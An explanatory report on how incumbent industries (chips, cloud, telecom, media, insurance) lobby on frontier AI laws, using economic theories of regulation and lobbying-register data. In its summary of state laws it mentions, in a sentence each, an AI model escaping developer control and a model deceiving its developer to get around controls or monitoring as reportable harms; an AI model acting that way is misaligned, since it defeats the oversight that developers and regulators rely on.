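# How incumbent industries outside AI labs shape the rules for frontier AI

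## The industries, the rules and the question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The European Union and three US states have passed laws that place safety duties on these companies. The companies lobby on AI law. Chip makers, cloud providers, telecom operators, media companies and insurers do too, and some of them also sit on the committees that write technical standards for AI. These five are incumbent industries, meaning established sectors whose main business is something other than training frontier models.

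Their lobbying could affect the rules against catastrophic risk, which is the risk that an AI system contributes to mass casualties or comparably extreme damage, including through misuse or loss of human control. An industry might strengthen those rules, weaken them, or take up so much of legislators' time with its own concerns that they never get to catastrophic risk. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* described something like the last case in Washington. Coalitions of chip, computing, cloud and data-centre companies had more influence than ever, while discussion of how to regulate the frontier developers had largely faded. But Axios attributed this to the White House's wish to see the developers succeed, so the coalitions may have had nothing to do with it. Much of the difficulty of the subject is in telling whether lobbying caused an outcome or merely coincided with it.

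### Who supplies what

Training a frontier model takes a very large amount of computation, and chip makers sell the processors that do it. Nvidia is the leading seller, and AMD is its main US rival. Few developers run all their processors in their own buildings. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own data centres and rent out computing power for training models and running them for customers.

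Telecom operators carry traffic between data centres and users. They are also large buyers of AI, which they use to run networks and answer customers, and many build services on models that other companies trained. EU law calls a company that builds on such models a downstream provider.

Media companies (newspapers, book publishers, film studios, record labels) own much of the material that models learn from. Copyright governs training data because training involves copying works, and copyright owners control copying, with exceptions that vary by country.

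Insurers pay out when a customer causes or suffers a loss that their policy covers, so they can bear part of the cost of an AI accident. This gives them a direct financial reason to want fewer accidents. It also gives them a reason to write AI exclusions, which are clauses that remove losses caused by AI from cover, and an insurer with a good exclusion has less need for a safety law.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are hybrid firms because they are cloud providers that also build or part-own frontier AI. Nvidia, a chip company, also trains models, including an open family called Nemotron. It makes sense to classify such a firm's positions one at a time. A position counts as an incumbent's when it concerns the cloud or chip business, and as a frontier developer's when it concerns model-making. For example, Microsoft acts as an incumbent if it objects to a rule that cloud providers must check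 their customers' identity, but as a frontier developer if it objects to the required contents of a developer's safety plan.

The sorting is imperfect. A cloud provider that argues for lighter obligations on developers may be protecting its largest customers, and trade associations often represent both kinds of member and put both kinds of request into one paper.

### The EU AI Act

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. The Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Parliament's research service updated that timeline in October 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the Act's two tiers of rules for general-purpose models.

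The lower tier covers, as a rule of thumb, models that took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train and that can generate language, images or video. Their providers must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model and meet their own legal obligations;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have reserved their rights;
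- publish a summary of the training content.

Free and open-source models can escape the two documentation duties, though not the two that concern copyright and training content.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not belong in this category. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Providers of models in this category must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

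In the lower tier, the copyright policy and the training summary are useful to media companies, and the documentation is useful to any telecom operator or insurer that builds on someone else's model. None of these is a frontier duty, meaning a legal obligation aimed at catastrophic risk. The frontier duties are in the upper tier, but even they match that definition only loosely, because "systemic risk" in the Act also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society at large.

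On the Commission's reading, an incumbent that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Hardly any telecom operator or insurer would come near that with a frontier model, so for most of them the Act's model rules apply to their suppliers.

Providers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice or by other means that the Commission finds adequate. Harmonised standards serve a similar purpose elsewhere in the Act. These are European technical standards, and anyone who follows one is legally presumed to comply with the relevant EU law.

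The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have two more years to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, and the Office opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. Incumbents that build on frontier models therefore have a formal way to complain about them.

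### The state laws in America

California came first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law's main provisions require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and extend protection for whistleblowers. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the bill digest in CalMatters' *SB 53*.

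SB 53 puts numbers on catastrophe. An analysis by the California State Assembly gives the definition as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's law uses the same figures. The bill text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, then names the kinds of conduct that count:

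- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

This definition is narrow. It excludes copyright infringement, lost jobs and unreliable customer-service bots, however costly they become. New York also expressly excludes a fall in share value from the damage that counts.

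The laws also reach very few companies. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold, and places its fullest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies at roughly five to eight and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. None of those five is a telecom operator, insurer or publisher, so an incumbent that lobbies on such a law usually has some motive other than avoiding the paperwork.

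New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same two thresholds. It counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a hybrid firm cannot stay below the revenue threshold by developing its models in a small subsidiary. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

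Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. California's law has a similar clause. Neither clause makes a particular standard compulsory, but both give members of standards committees some indirect influence over what a framework contains.

*Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), a section of the state's code, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. California allows 15 days for ordinary reports. New York's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring,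 even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The registration requirement is New York's own addition. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which must be renewed at least every two years. Developers share the cost of the office that supervises them, which publishes a list of those that have filed. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported under a headline about $1 million fines. But the penalty for failing to file, set in the registration section, is $1,000 a day. Fines of up to $1 million, and $3 million for later violations,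 cover things like missing safety documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own framework. The supervising office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates New York's insurers.

Illinois follows in 2027 with SB 315, which adds independent audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, groups the three state laws together as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for such a fast-moving technology. Congress could still preempt, or override, all three laws. Short of that, New York's act lets its office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict.

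### Export controls and India's guidelines

US export controls require a government licence to sell advanced AI chips to certain countries or buyers. They act before model development, by limiting who can buy the hardware, and place no safety duty on the developer.

The controls have changed considerably in a year. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) notes that restrictions on blacklisted buyers stayed in place throughout, and describes how a Chinese military-linked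 university obtained two H200s from a local reseller. Commerce issued another interim rule on 16 November, and members of both parties want tighter controls in the year-end defence bill.

An export licensing decision can open or close a market of several hundred thousand chips, which no safety-framework law does. Officials defend export controls mainly on national security grounds, so a chip maker's opposition to them is weak evidence of its views on duties for frontier AI developers.

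India has no counterpart to the European or American frontier laws. Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued AI governance guidelines in November 2025, but they are largely non-binding and rely on principles, existing statutes and voluntary commitments. Because India has almost no frontier duties to weaken, it is more useful to ask whether an industry there has proposed any than whether it has tried to weaken them.

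### Four tests

"Helping" and "crowding out" are loose terms, and an industry's conduct can look good or bad depending on the part examined. Four tests make the comparison stricter.

1. The mention test: do the industry's own papers mention catastrophic risk?
2. The duty test: did its demand add a frontier duty, weaken one, or spare it, in the sense of leaving it as it was?
3. The attention test: did its issue take time or bargaining room from frontier duties?
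4. The fate test: did its support or opposition decide whether a law with frontier duties passed?

The mention test is the easiest to run but provides the weakest evidence. A publisher may leave bioweapons out of a paper on copyright because it has nothing to add about them, so silence does not show opposition. A sentence of concern in an introduction does not commit the writer to anything. The duty test requires comparing the wording of the request with the wording of the law. A carve-out, a clause that exempts a named industry or activity, weakens a frontier duty only if the duty would otherwise have applied to that industry or activity. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's lobbying shifts a rule away from the public interest and towards the industry's own.

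Crowding out, the displacement of catastrophic-risk rules by other AI issues, is harder to establish. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that "Congress has limited bandwidth, and AI became the bucket where everything gets dumped." This lobbyist's impression is plausible, but a full agenda shows only that issues were competing for time. Establishing crowding out also requires evidence that legislators would otherwise have spent the time on frontier duties, or that somebody traded a duty away. The fate test faces a more severe version of the same problem, because few laws depend on one supporter and lobbyists have an incentive to exaggerate their part in a victory.

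An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose a state bill requires frontier developers to report serious incidents and undergo yearly audits. Newspaper publishers offer to support it if it also makes developers list the copyrighted works they trained on. Their paper never mentions catastrophic risk, and they ask for no change to either safety duty. The committee then spends most of its hearings on copyright, and the sponsor drops the audits to keep developers from abandoning the bill over the new list. On the final vote, the publishers win over three hesitant members, and the bill passes by two votes with incident reporting intact. The publishers fail the mention test, but their requests leave both safety duties unchanged. They do badly on the attention test because their demand led to the loss of the audits, and well on the fate test because their support got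 the rest of the bill passed. Whether they did more good than harm depends on whether the original bill, audits included, could have passed without them.

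## Why outside industries lobby on frontier AI

Most theories of lobbying explain why an industry tries to shape the rules that bind it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses two of the classic theories to argue that companies like Google and Facebook will help write technology law. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists growing regulatory capture among the risks of a market with only a few model makers. Frontier AI laws don't bind newspapers or insurers, so they need some other reason to spend money lobbying on them. The older theories supply such reasons, though they were mostly developed to explain industries like railways, coal and butter.

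### Who pays for a lobbyist

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a shared interest don't necessarily act on it. If a law helps everyone in a large group, each member benefits whether or not they helped pay for the campaign. A self-interested member therefore leaves the paying to others, even when the whole group agrees on the goal. The exceptions are small groups, groups that can force members to contribute, and groups that give contributors a separate benefit.

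Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost one firm $2 billion and lower a risk for 300 million people. The lower risk is worth $10 to each person, or $3 billion in total. Suppose also that $20 million of lobbying for or against the rule changes its chance of passing by ten percentage points.

The firm spends $20 million and saves $200 million on average. The same $20 million would bring the public an expected $300 million, but nobody spends on behalf of the public as a whole. A person who gives $10 to the campaign raises the rule's chance of passing by one in 20 million, for an expected personal return of $0.0000005. Reading the bill would take most people time worth more than $10. So only the firm hires lobbyists, although the rule would leave the country $1 billion better off.

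Three firms might share the $2 billion loss, with $1.2 billion falling on the largest, $600 million on the second and $200 million on the smallest. Each dollar of lobbying would then save them $10 in total, including $6 for the largest and $1 for the smallest. The smallest firm would only break even by contributing, and the second could wait for the largest to pay. Olson called this a tendency towards the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He also expected small groups to spend less than would be best for the group. As extra lobbying becomes less effective, the largest firm stops when another dollar would save it only a dollar, even though that dollar would save the three firms about $1.67 in total.

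Chip making is close to the one-firm case, since Nvidia would bear much of any loss of sales. Copyright is further from it, because many newspapers, authors and record labels share the stake. Olson's theory predicts that a few big companies will carry the copyright campaign, or that a trade association will run it with money from members who joined for other services. The public's problem is acute for protection against catastrophic risk, because each of a very large number of people gets a small and uncertain benefit. The theory implies too little lobbying for such protection unless somebody with a concentrated stake happens to want the same rule.

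### Rules for somebody else's industry

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler treated regulation as something industries buy. An industry can supply the votes and resources that political parties need, while voters have little reason to study a rule that costs each of them a small amount. Stigler took from Olson the idea that producers, as a compact group, will organise better than consumers (ProMarket, 2021).

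Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, barriers to new rivals, help with fixing prices, and power over substitutes and complements. The last is the one that gives an industry a reason to lobby on another industry's rules. Butter makers, in Stigler's example, want to hold back margarine, a substitute that competes with butter, and encourage bread, a complement that customers buy along with it.

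Stigler's main example was state limits on trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. By the early 1930s every US state restricted their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the states and found looser weight limits where farmers had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (trucks competed less on long hauls) and where roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The road result could also reflect states protecting poor roads from damage by heavy trucks.

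Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. The economist Sam Peltzman took a more moderate view, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule can improve safety and still favour large companies, as drug-approval requirements do, because small companies struggle to afford compliance.

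A rule that serves two purposes can attract two groups of supporters. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) names its theory after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) adds that the bootleggers' support usually depends on a rule's details. They wanted a ban on Sunday sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking would have ruined them. Yandle's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty eastern coal, whose cleaner western rivals lost their advantage.

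Frontier AI could produce similar alliances. For example, a safety charity and an insurers' association might both support a bill requiring yearly audits of developers. The charity would want auditors to catch dangerous models, and the insurers would want the results to price policies. If the sponsor then amended the bill so that only the regulator saw the results, the charity would probably keep supporting it and the insurers would probably lose interest. Seeing who withdraws after such an amendment is probably a better guide to each group's motives than its statement of support.

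### Paperwork and attention

An industry can also shape rules in its favor without persuading anyone. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens when US agencies write technical rules. The law requires an agency to consider everything people send it, but doesn't limit how much they send. A well-funded group can therefore keep up a stream of comments, data, meetings and threatened lawsuits for as long as the agency works on the rule. Groups that represent the general public run out of money or expertise and drop out. Agency staff are left with a one-sided record and the threat of a lawsuit from only the well-funded side, which probably affects at least some of their choices.

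Companies can gain influence over regulators by giving them more technical material than they can handle, which Wagner calls information capture. It works without bribes or job offers, even on officials who are trying to resist, and it can happen without anyone planning it. Wagner's main examples are pollution rules, but rules for AI chips and data centres are similarly technical, and the companies know more about their products than any official does. A long submission doesn't prove information capture, since it may simply be useful. Better evidence would be that public-interest groups took part early and withdrew as the material piled up.

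Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry about nearly the opposite tactic, in which an industry tells officials to wait for more evidence, as tobacco and fossil-fuel interests did to delay regulation. The paper also cautions against treating everyone who asks for evidence on AI as a single camp. Its example of industry involvement is an article that called for evidence-based AI policy without disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had business ties. One of the five was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded technology companies such as Databricks. The example is better evidence about technology companies than about insurers, publishers or telecom operators.

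Legislators' attention is also limited. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) studied how policymakers choose which of their many problems to deal with. They also developed punctuated-equilibrium theory, which tries to explain why policy mostly changes in small steps but occasionally changes sharply. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* gives the theory's two main elements as issue definition (what people take a problem to be about) and agenda setting (whether institutions take it up). If publishers persuade a committee that AI is mainly a copyright problem, they change what its witnesses will discuss without opposing any safety rule.

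Attention to one issue can crowd out others, but it can also spread. A committee that has spent months on training data may find it easier to take up dangerous capabilities next, because it already has the staff and contacts. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Policy & Politics, 2024) leaves open whether restricting the agenda to one set of conflicts legitimises those conflicts or sends attention towards other issues.

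### What counts as capture

Stigler's article is the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never used the phrase. Stigler thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects, by finding out who gained. The flaw in this method, as the economist Roger Noll saw, is that a search for winners is virtually certain to find some, because every regulation moves money around.

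Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more. In their definition, an industry captures regulation only if it deliberately and "consistently or repeatedly" directs it away from the public interest and towards its own. On their standard, anyone who alleges capture should:

1. give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it wrong;
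2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry meant to bring about the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss use "regulated industry" as shorthand and accept that other interests can capture a rule too. So publishers could in principle capture an AI law that places no duties on them.

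They call the fact that a rule suits an industry "deeply insufficient" as evidence of capture. The benefit might come from coincidence, a mistake or bureaucratic drift, or be a by-product of a good rule. Suppose a state makes developers publish reports of serious incidents, and insurers use the reports to write more profitable policies. This isn't capture, even if the insurers lobbied for the law, because policy hasn't shifted away from the public interest. Suppose instead that insurers persuade the state to keep the reports from the public and give them only to licensed insurers. Policy has then shifted away from the public interest, and a researcher could document the cause with the first draft, the amendment and the letter that asked for it.

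Motive doesn't prove capture either. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the federal railway regulator, because the railways could use it. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only that one interested person predicted capture. Likewise, an AI lobbyist's boast of influence doesn't prove that the lobbyist had any.

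Regulatory capture can loosen rules as well as create them. Carpenter and Moss call capture that loosens rules "corrosive capture", and mention federal preemption of state rules as a favourite tool of deregulation under President George W. Bush. They also separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefits but leaves it worth having. So proof that an industry had distorted a frontier AI law would not be enough reason to repeal it.

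The people who devised the test admit that some real cases will fail it because intent is hard to document. The unplanned information capture that Wagner describes will always fail, however badly it distorts a rule. For frontier AI, the first step of the test may be the hardest, because people disagree so widely about the size of the risk that they also disagree about which rule would serve the public.

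### Predictions for the five industries

The predictions below follow from the assumption that an industry lobbies according to how a rule affects its own sales, costs and legal exposure, and says little where it has little at stake. They concern only a company's incumbent business. For copyright rules, a telecom operator that owns a film studio counts as a media company.

Training frontier models increases sales of chips and cloud services. Telecom operators want the models they buy to be cheap, well documented and backed by a supplier who takes responsibility when the models fail. Media companies compete for readers with chatbots trained on their work. Insurers need data on accidents. They also benefit from liability because it makes customers want insurance, but only as long as insurers can price the losses.

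| Industry | Issue | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Frontier duty | Opposes limits on training; says little about safety paperwork | It supports a cap on training, or spends heavily against a disclosure-only law |
| Chips | Liability | Resists liability for hardware suppliers only | It accepts supplier liability, or campaigns against liability confined to developers |
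| Chips | Export controls | Opposes them, and spends more here than on the other three issues | It seeks tighter limits on its own sales, or spends more on another of the issues |
| Chips | Copyright | Mildly favours free use of training data | It supports compulsory payment to copyright owners |
| Cloud | Frontier duty | Accepts duties on developers; resists having to check customers | It asks for a duty to check its own customers |
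| Cloud | Liability | Wants a carve-out for companies that only host models | It accepts liability for models it only hosts |
| Cloud | Export controls | Tolerates limits on chip sales to foreign rivals; opposes limits on its own data centres abroad | It campaigns for sales to those rivals, or accepts limits on its own sites |
| Cloud | Copyright | Favours free use of training data | It supports compulsory payment |
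| Telecom | Frontier duty | Wants developers to share information, and wants companies that build on models exempt | It seeks lighter information duties for developers, or volunteers for duties itself |
| Telecom | Liability | Wants developers to bear it | It defends a liability shield for developers |
| Telecom | Export controls | Says little | Its associations make chip exports a main request |
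| Telecom | Copyright | Says little | Its associations campaign on training data |
| Media | Frontier duty | Says little unless the bill also covers training data | It campaigns on a safety bill with no such clause |
| Media | Liability | Supports liability for copying and false statements; ignores physical harm | It opposes such liability, or leads a campaign on mass-casualty harm |
| Media | Export controls | Says little | It lobbies on them repeatedly |
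| Media | Copyright | Demands consent and payment, and spends most here | It accepts free training use, or spends more on another of the issues |
| Insurance | Frontier duty | Supports audits and incident reports, but less once AI exclusions protect it | It opposes them, or fully protected insurers lobby as hard as exposed ones |
| Insurance | Liability | Wants clear liability with a ceiling | It supports unlimited liability, or none for developers |
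| Insurance | Export controls | Says little | It lobbies on them repeatedly |
| Insurance | Copyright | Says little, and prices or excludes the claims | It takes a side on training data |

Some of these predictions would mean little if they turned out right, because any theory of self-interest implies that chip makers dislike export controls and that publishers want to be paid. The cloud prediction on exports is riskier because it requires cloud providers to disagree with their own chip suppliers. The insurance prediction on frontier duties is also riskier because it requires support for those duties to fall as insurance exclusions spread.

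The theories also disagree in places. Peltzman's point about compliance costs suggests that a large cloud provider might welcome a duty to check customers if smaller rivals couldn't afford it. The table instead predicts that large providers will resist, on the guess that the lost business would outweigh the advantage over rivals. If they ask for the duty, that guess is wrong, and it would be a mistake to then count their request as a success for the theory.

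No industry in the table acts because it fears a catastrophe. On these theories, an outside industry strengthens a duty on frontier AI only when it also benefits from that duty, for example by getting accident data or a supplier to blame. The clearest evidence against this approach would be an industry that spent its own money and political favours on a duty that gave it nothing its competitors and customers didn't also get.

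## Lobbying registers

Several of the predictions above are about spending. For instance, chip makers should spend more on export controls than on other AI issues, and media companies should spend most on copyright. One place to check these predictions is lobbying registers, the public records in which lobbyists declare their clients, spending and subjects. The registers are good evidence of who lobbied but not of what the lobbyists wanted.

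### What an American filing contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms and organisations that employ their own lobbyists to report to Congress every quarter. Firms report their income from each client, while organisations with in-house lobbyists report their total lobbying expenses, including payments to outside firms. Filers choose broad issue areas from a fixed list and describe the specific issues in free text. They also list their lobbyists, any government posts the lobbyists previously held, and the chambers and agencies they contacted.

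In its own filing, Nvidia (2026) reported lobbying expenses of $1.29 million for the first quarter of the year. It listed five issue areas: trade, energy, labour and antitrust, the computer industry, and defence. Under trade, it named the annual defence bill and three bills on chip exports. Under the other four, it gave only general subjects, such as "semiconductor design & fabrication, and artificial intelligence", and noted that no specific legislation was pending. The same five people lobbied in all five areas, and four of them had worked in government.

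The filing doesn't show how much of the $1.29 million went on exports or whether Nvidia wanted the three bills to pass, and the law doesn't require it to. Congress.wiki's *American Property Casualty Insurance Association*, a profile on a website that summarises filings, estimates spending on each issue by dividing each amount evenly among the issues in the filing. That method would assign $258,000 to each of Nvidia's five areas, including trade and defence, although Nvidia named bills only under trade.

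Some lobbying doesn't appear in these reports. Ian Kalin, who runs the defence company TurbineOne, told Bloomberg Government that a lobbying firm advises the company on how to talk about AI. The firm hasn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees. The federal law also covers only federal lobbying. The American laws that impose duties on frontier AI developers were passed by California, New York and Illinois, where lobbyists report under state rules. A publisher or telecom operator could have lobbied against California's SB 53 for a year without appearing in any federal report.

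### Public Citizen's count

The fullest count of federal AI lobbyists comes from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants stricter AI regulation. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House filings from 2020 to 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as facial recognition. About 90% of the lobbyists they found for 2025 had mentioned artificial intelligence itself.

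A single mention of AI was enough for a lobbyist to be counted, so someone who spent the year on taxes and wrote "AI" in one quarterly report counts as much as someone who worked only on AI. The search also misses people, as Tanglis and O'Grady point out, because a lobbyist who worked on data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure" doesn't appear in their totals.

By this count, 3,570 people lobbied on AI in 2025 (26% of all federal lobbyists), up from 1,332 (11%) in 2022. The number who mentioned data centres rose from 68 to 406 over the same period.

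Many lobbyists have several clients, so the study also counts each lobbyist-client pair. It found 6,110 pairs in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of them, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest. The study's sector figures are all counts of pairs, although it labels them as lobbyists.

Software and services led the sectors with 1,448 pairs, followed by media and entertainment with 434 and financial services with 382. Tanglis and O'Grady rank semiconductors seventh, insurance twelfth and telecom thirteenth, each with at least 50 pairs. Cloud computing has no separate category. Tanglis and O'Grady count Microsoft as software and Google as media, and Amazon is a retailer in the industrial classification they use.

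The figures for individual clients are easier to use:

| Client | Business | AI lobbyists in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud and software (hybrid firm) | 63 |
| Meta | Social media; also a frontier developer | 55 |
| Amazon | Cloud and retail (hybrid firm) | 48 |
| Google | Cloud, search and advertising (hybrid firm) | 45 |
| AMD | Chips | 43 |
| Oracle | Cloud and software | 30 |
| Netflix | Media | 30 |
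| Comcast | Telecom and media | 29 |
| Nvidia | Chips | 28 |

The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every kind, had the most lobbyists, with 91. Nvidia had 28, more than OpenAI, Anthropic, or any insurer or insurers' association. AMD had more than Nvidia, even though Nvidia sells far more AI chips and has more to lose from export controls, which is a reason to be wary of headcounts.

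Most of these people also work on other issues. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 88 lobbyists working on any subject for Google's parent company and 86 for Meta in the first quarter of 2026. Compared with the AI counts for 2025, these totals suggest that somewhat more than half of each company's lobbyists mention AI. This is only a rough estimate because the periods and methods differ.

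### Whether Meta counts as media

The media category ranks second, but it includes Meta, with 55 pairs, and Google, with 45. Both companies train frontier models, and together they account for 23% of the total. The ranking therefore doesn't show by itself that publishers, studios and record labels have become one of the main forces in AI lobbying.

Without them, the other 52 media clients have 334 pairs, or about six each, and media's share of the 5,016 corporate pairs falls from 8.7% to 6.7%. Media drops behind financial services, and possibly behind health care equipment and services, which ranks fourth.

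That is still a large presence, but the remaining clients could easily want different things from a copyright bill. They include News Corp, which owns newspapers and a book publisher, and Netflix and Spotify, which license much of their material from others.

Putting both groups under "media" would distort spending figures even more, because the total would mostly reflect Meta's spending. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold 2026). The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, paid outside lobbyists a little over $1 million for AI-related work in all of 2025.

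Moving Meta and Google to another category only partly solves the problem, because a hybrid firm like Google has to be classified separately for each position it takes, and American filings don't list those positions.

### What the lobbying costs

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* adds up what outside lobbying firms earned from clients whose filings mention AI or related terms, such as "chatbot" and "smart glasses". The total for 2025 was almost $130 million, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter.

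This measure can count a firm's whole fee even when AI was one of many subjects. It also leaves out the reports that companies file themselves. The RIAA comes close to Nvidia on this measure. ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, paid outside lobbyists more than AMD, Apple or Anthropic did.

The music industry appears to buy about as much outside lobbying help on AI as some large technology companies do. This does not mean that songwriters outspent Anthropic by a similar margin overall. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) puts Anthropic's total lobbying spending in 2025 at $3.1 million, including its own staff.

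The companies' own reports show that Anthropic had overtaken Nvidia in lobbying spending by the first quarter of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) puts Anthropic's second-quarter spending at $1.97 million, up 26% in three months. That implies about $1.56 million in the first quarter, when Nvidia spent $1.29 million. Despite the headline, OpenAI was still slightly behind Nvidia in the second quarter, spending $1.2 million to Nvidia's $1.25 million.

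Spending rose again in the third quarter. Government watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a combined $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, 22% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the figures in Stan's article add up to only $4.42 million. POGO may have added outside firms' fees to company totals that already included them. Until somebody explains the difference, the $7.5 million shouldn't go into the same series as the figures for earlier quarters.

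Company totals also cover lobbying on every subject, so they are a poor guide to spending on AI lobbying outside the AI industry. Verizon, the telecom operator, spent $3.4 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to a copy of its filing from the data company Quiver Quantitative. This was more than Nvidia and Anthropic combined, but the filing opens with the federal budget and a long run of broadband bills. Legis1 reported that the American Property Casualty Insurance Association spent $2.14 million in the second quarter, more than Anthropic, but that total doesn't show whether insurers care about AI.

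### Filings from the five industries

The free-text entries are more informative than the totals because they often name bills.

The three bills Nvidia listed all concern chip exports. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review sales to certain countries, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreign customers who rent chips through the cloud. Nvidia's filing for the previous quarter, as copied by Quiver Quantitative, also listed the Chip Security Act and the defence bill. This fits the prediction that exports matter most to chip makers, but it can't confirm the prediction's claim about spending.

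Telecom filings are mostly about broadband. Verizon's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the second quarter of 2025, in the U.S. Senate's database, lists dozens of bills and includes the entry "AI moratorium" under both the budget and telecommunications. The moratorium was a proposal in the House budget bill to stop states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. It could have blocked state rules for frontier AI, so this entry is closer to frontier safety than anything else in the incumbents' filings described here. The report doesn't show whether Verizon supported or opposed the moratorium.

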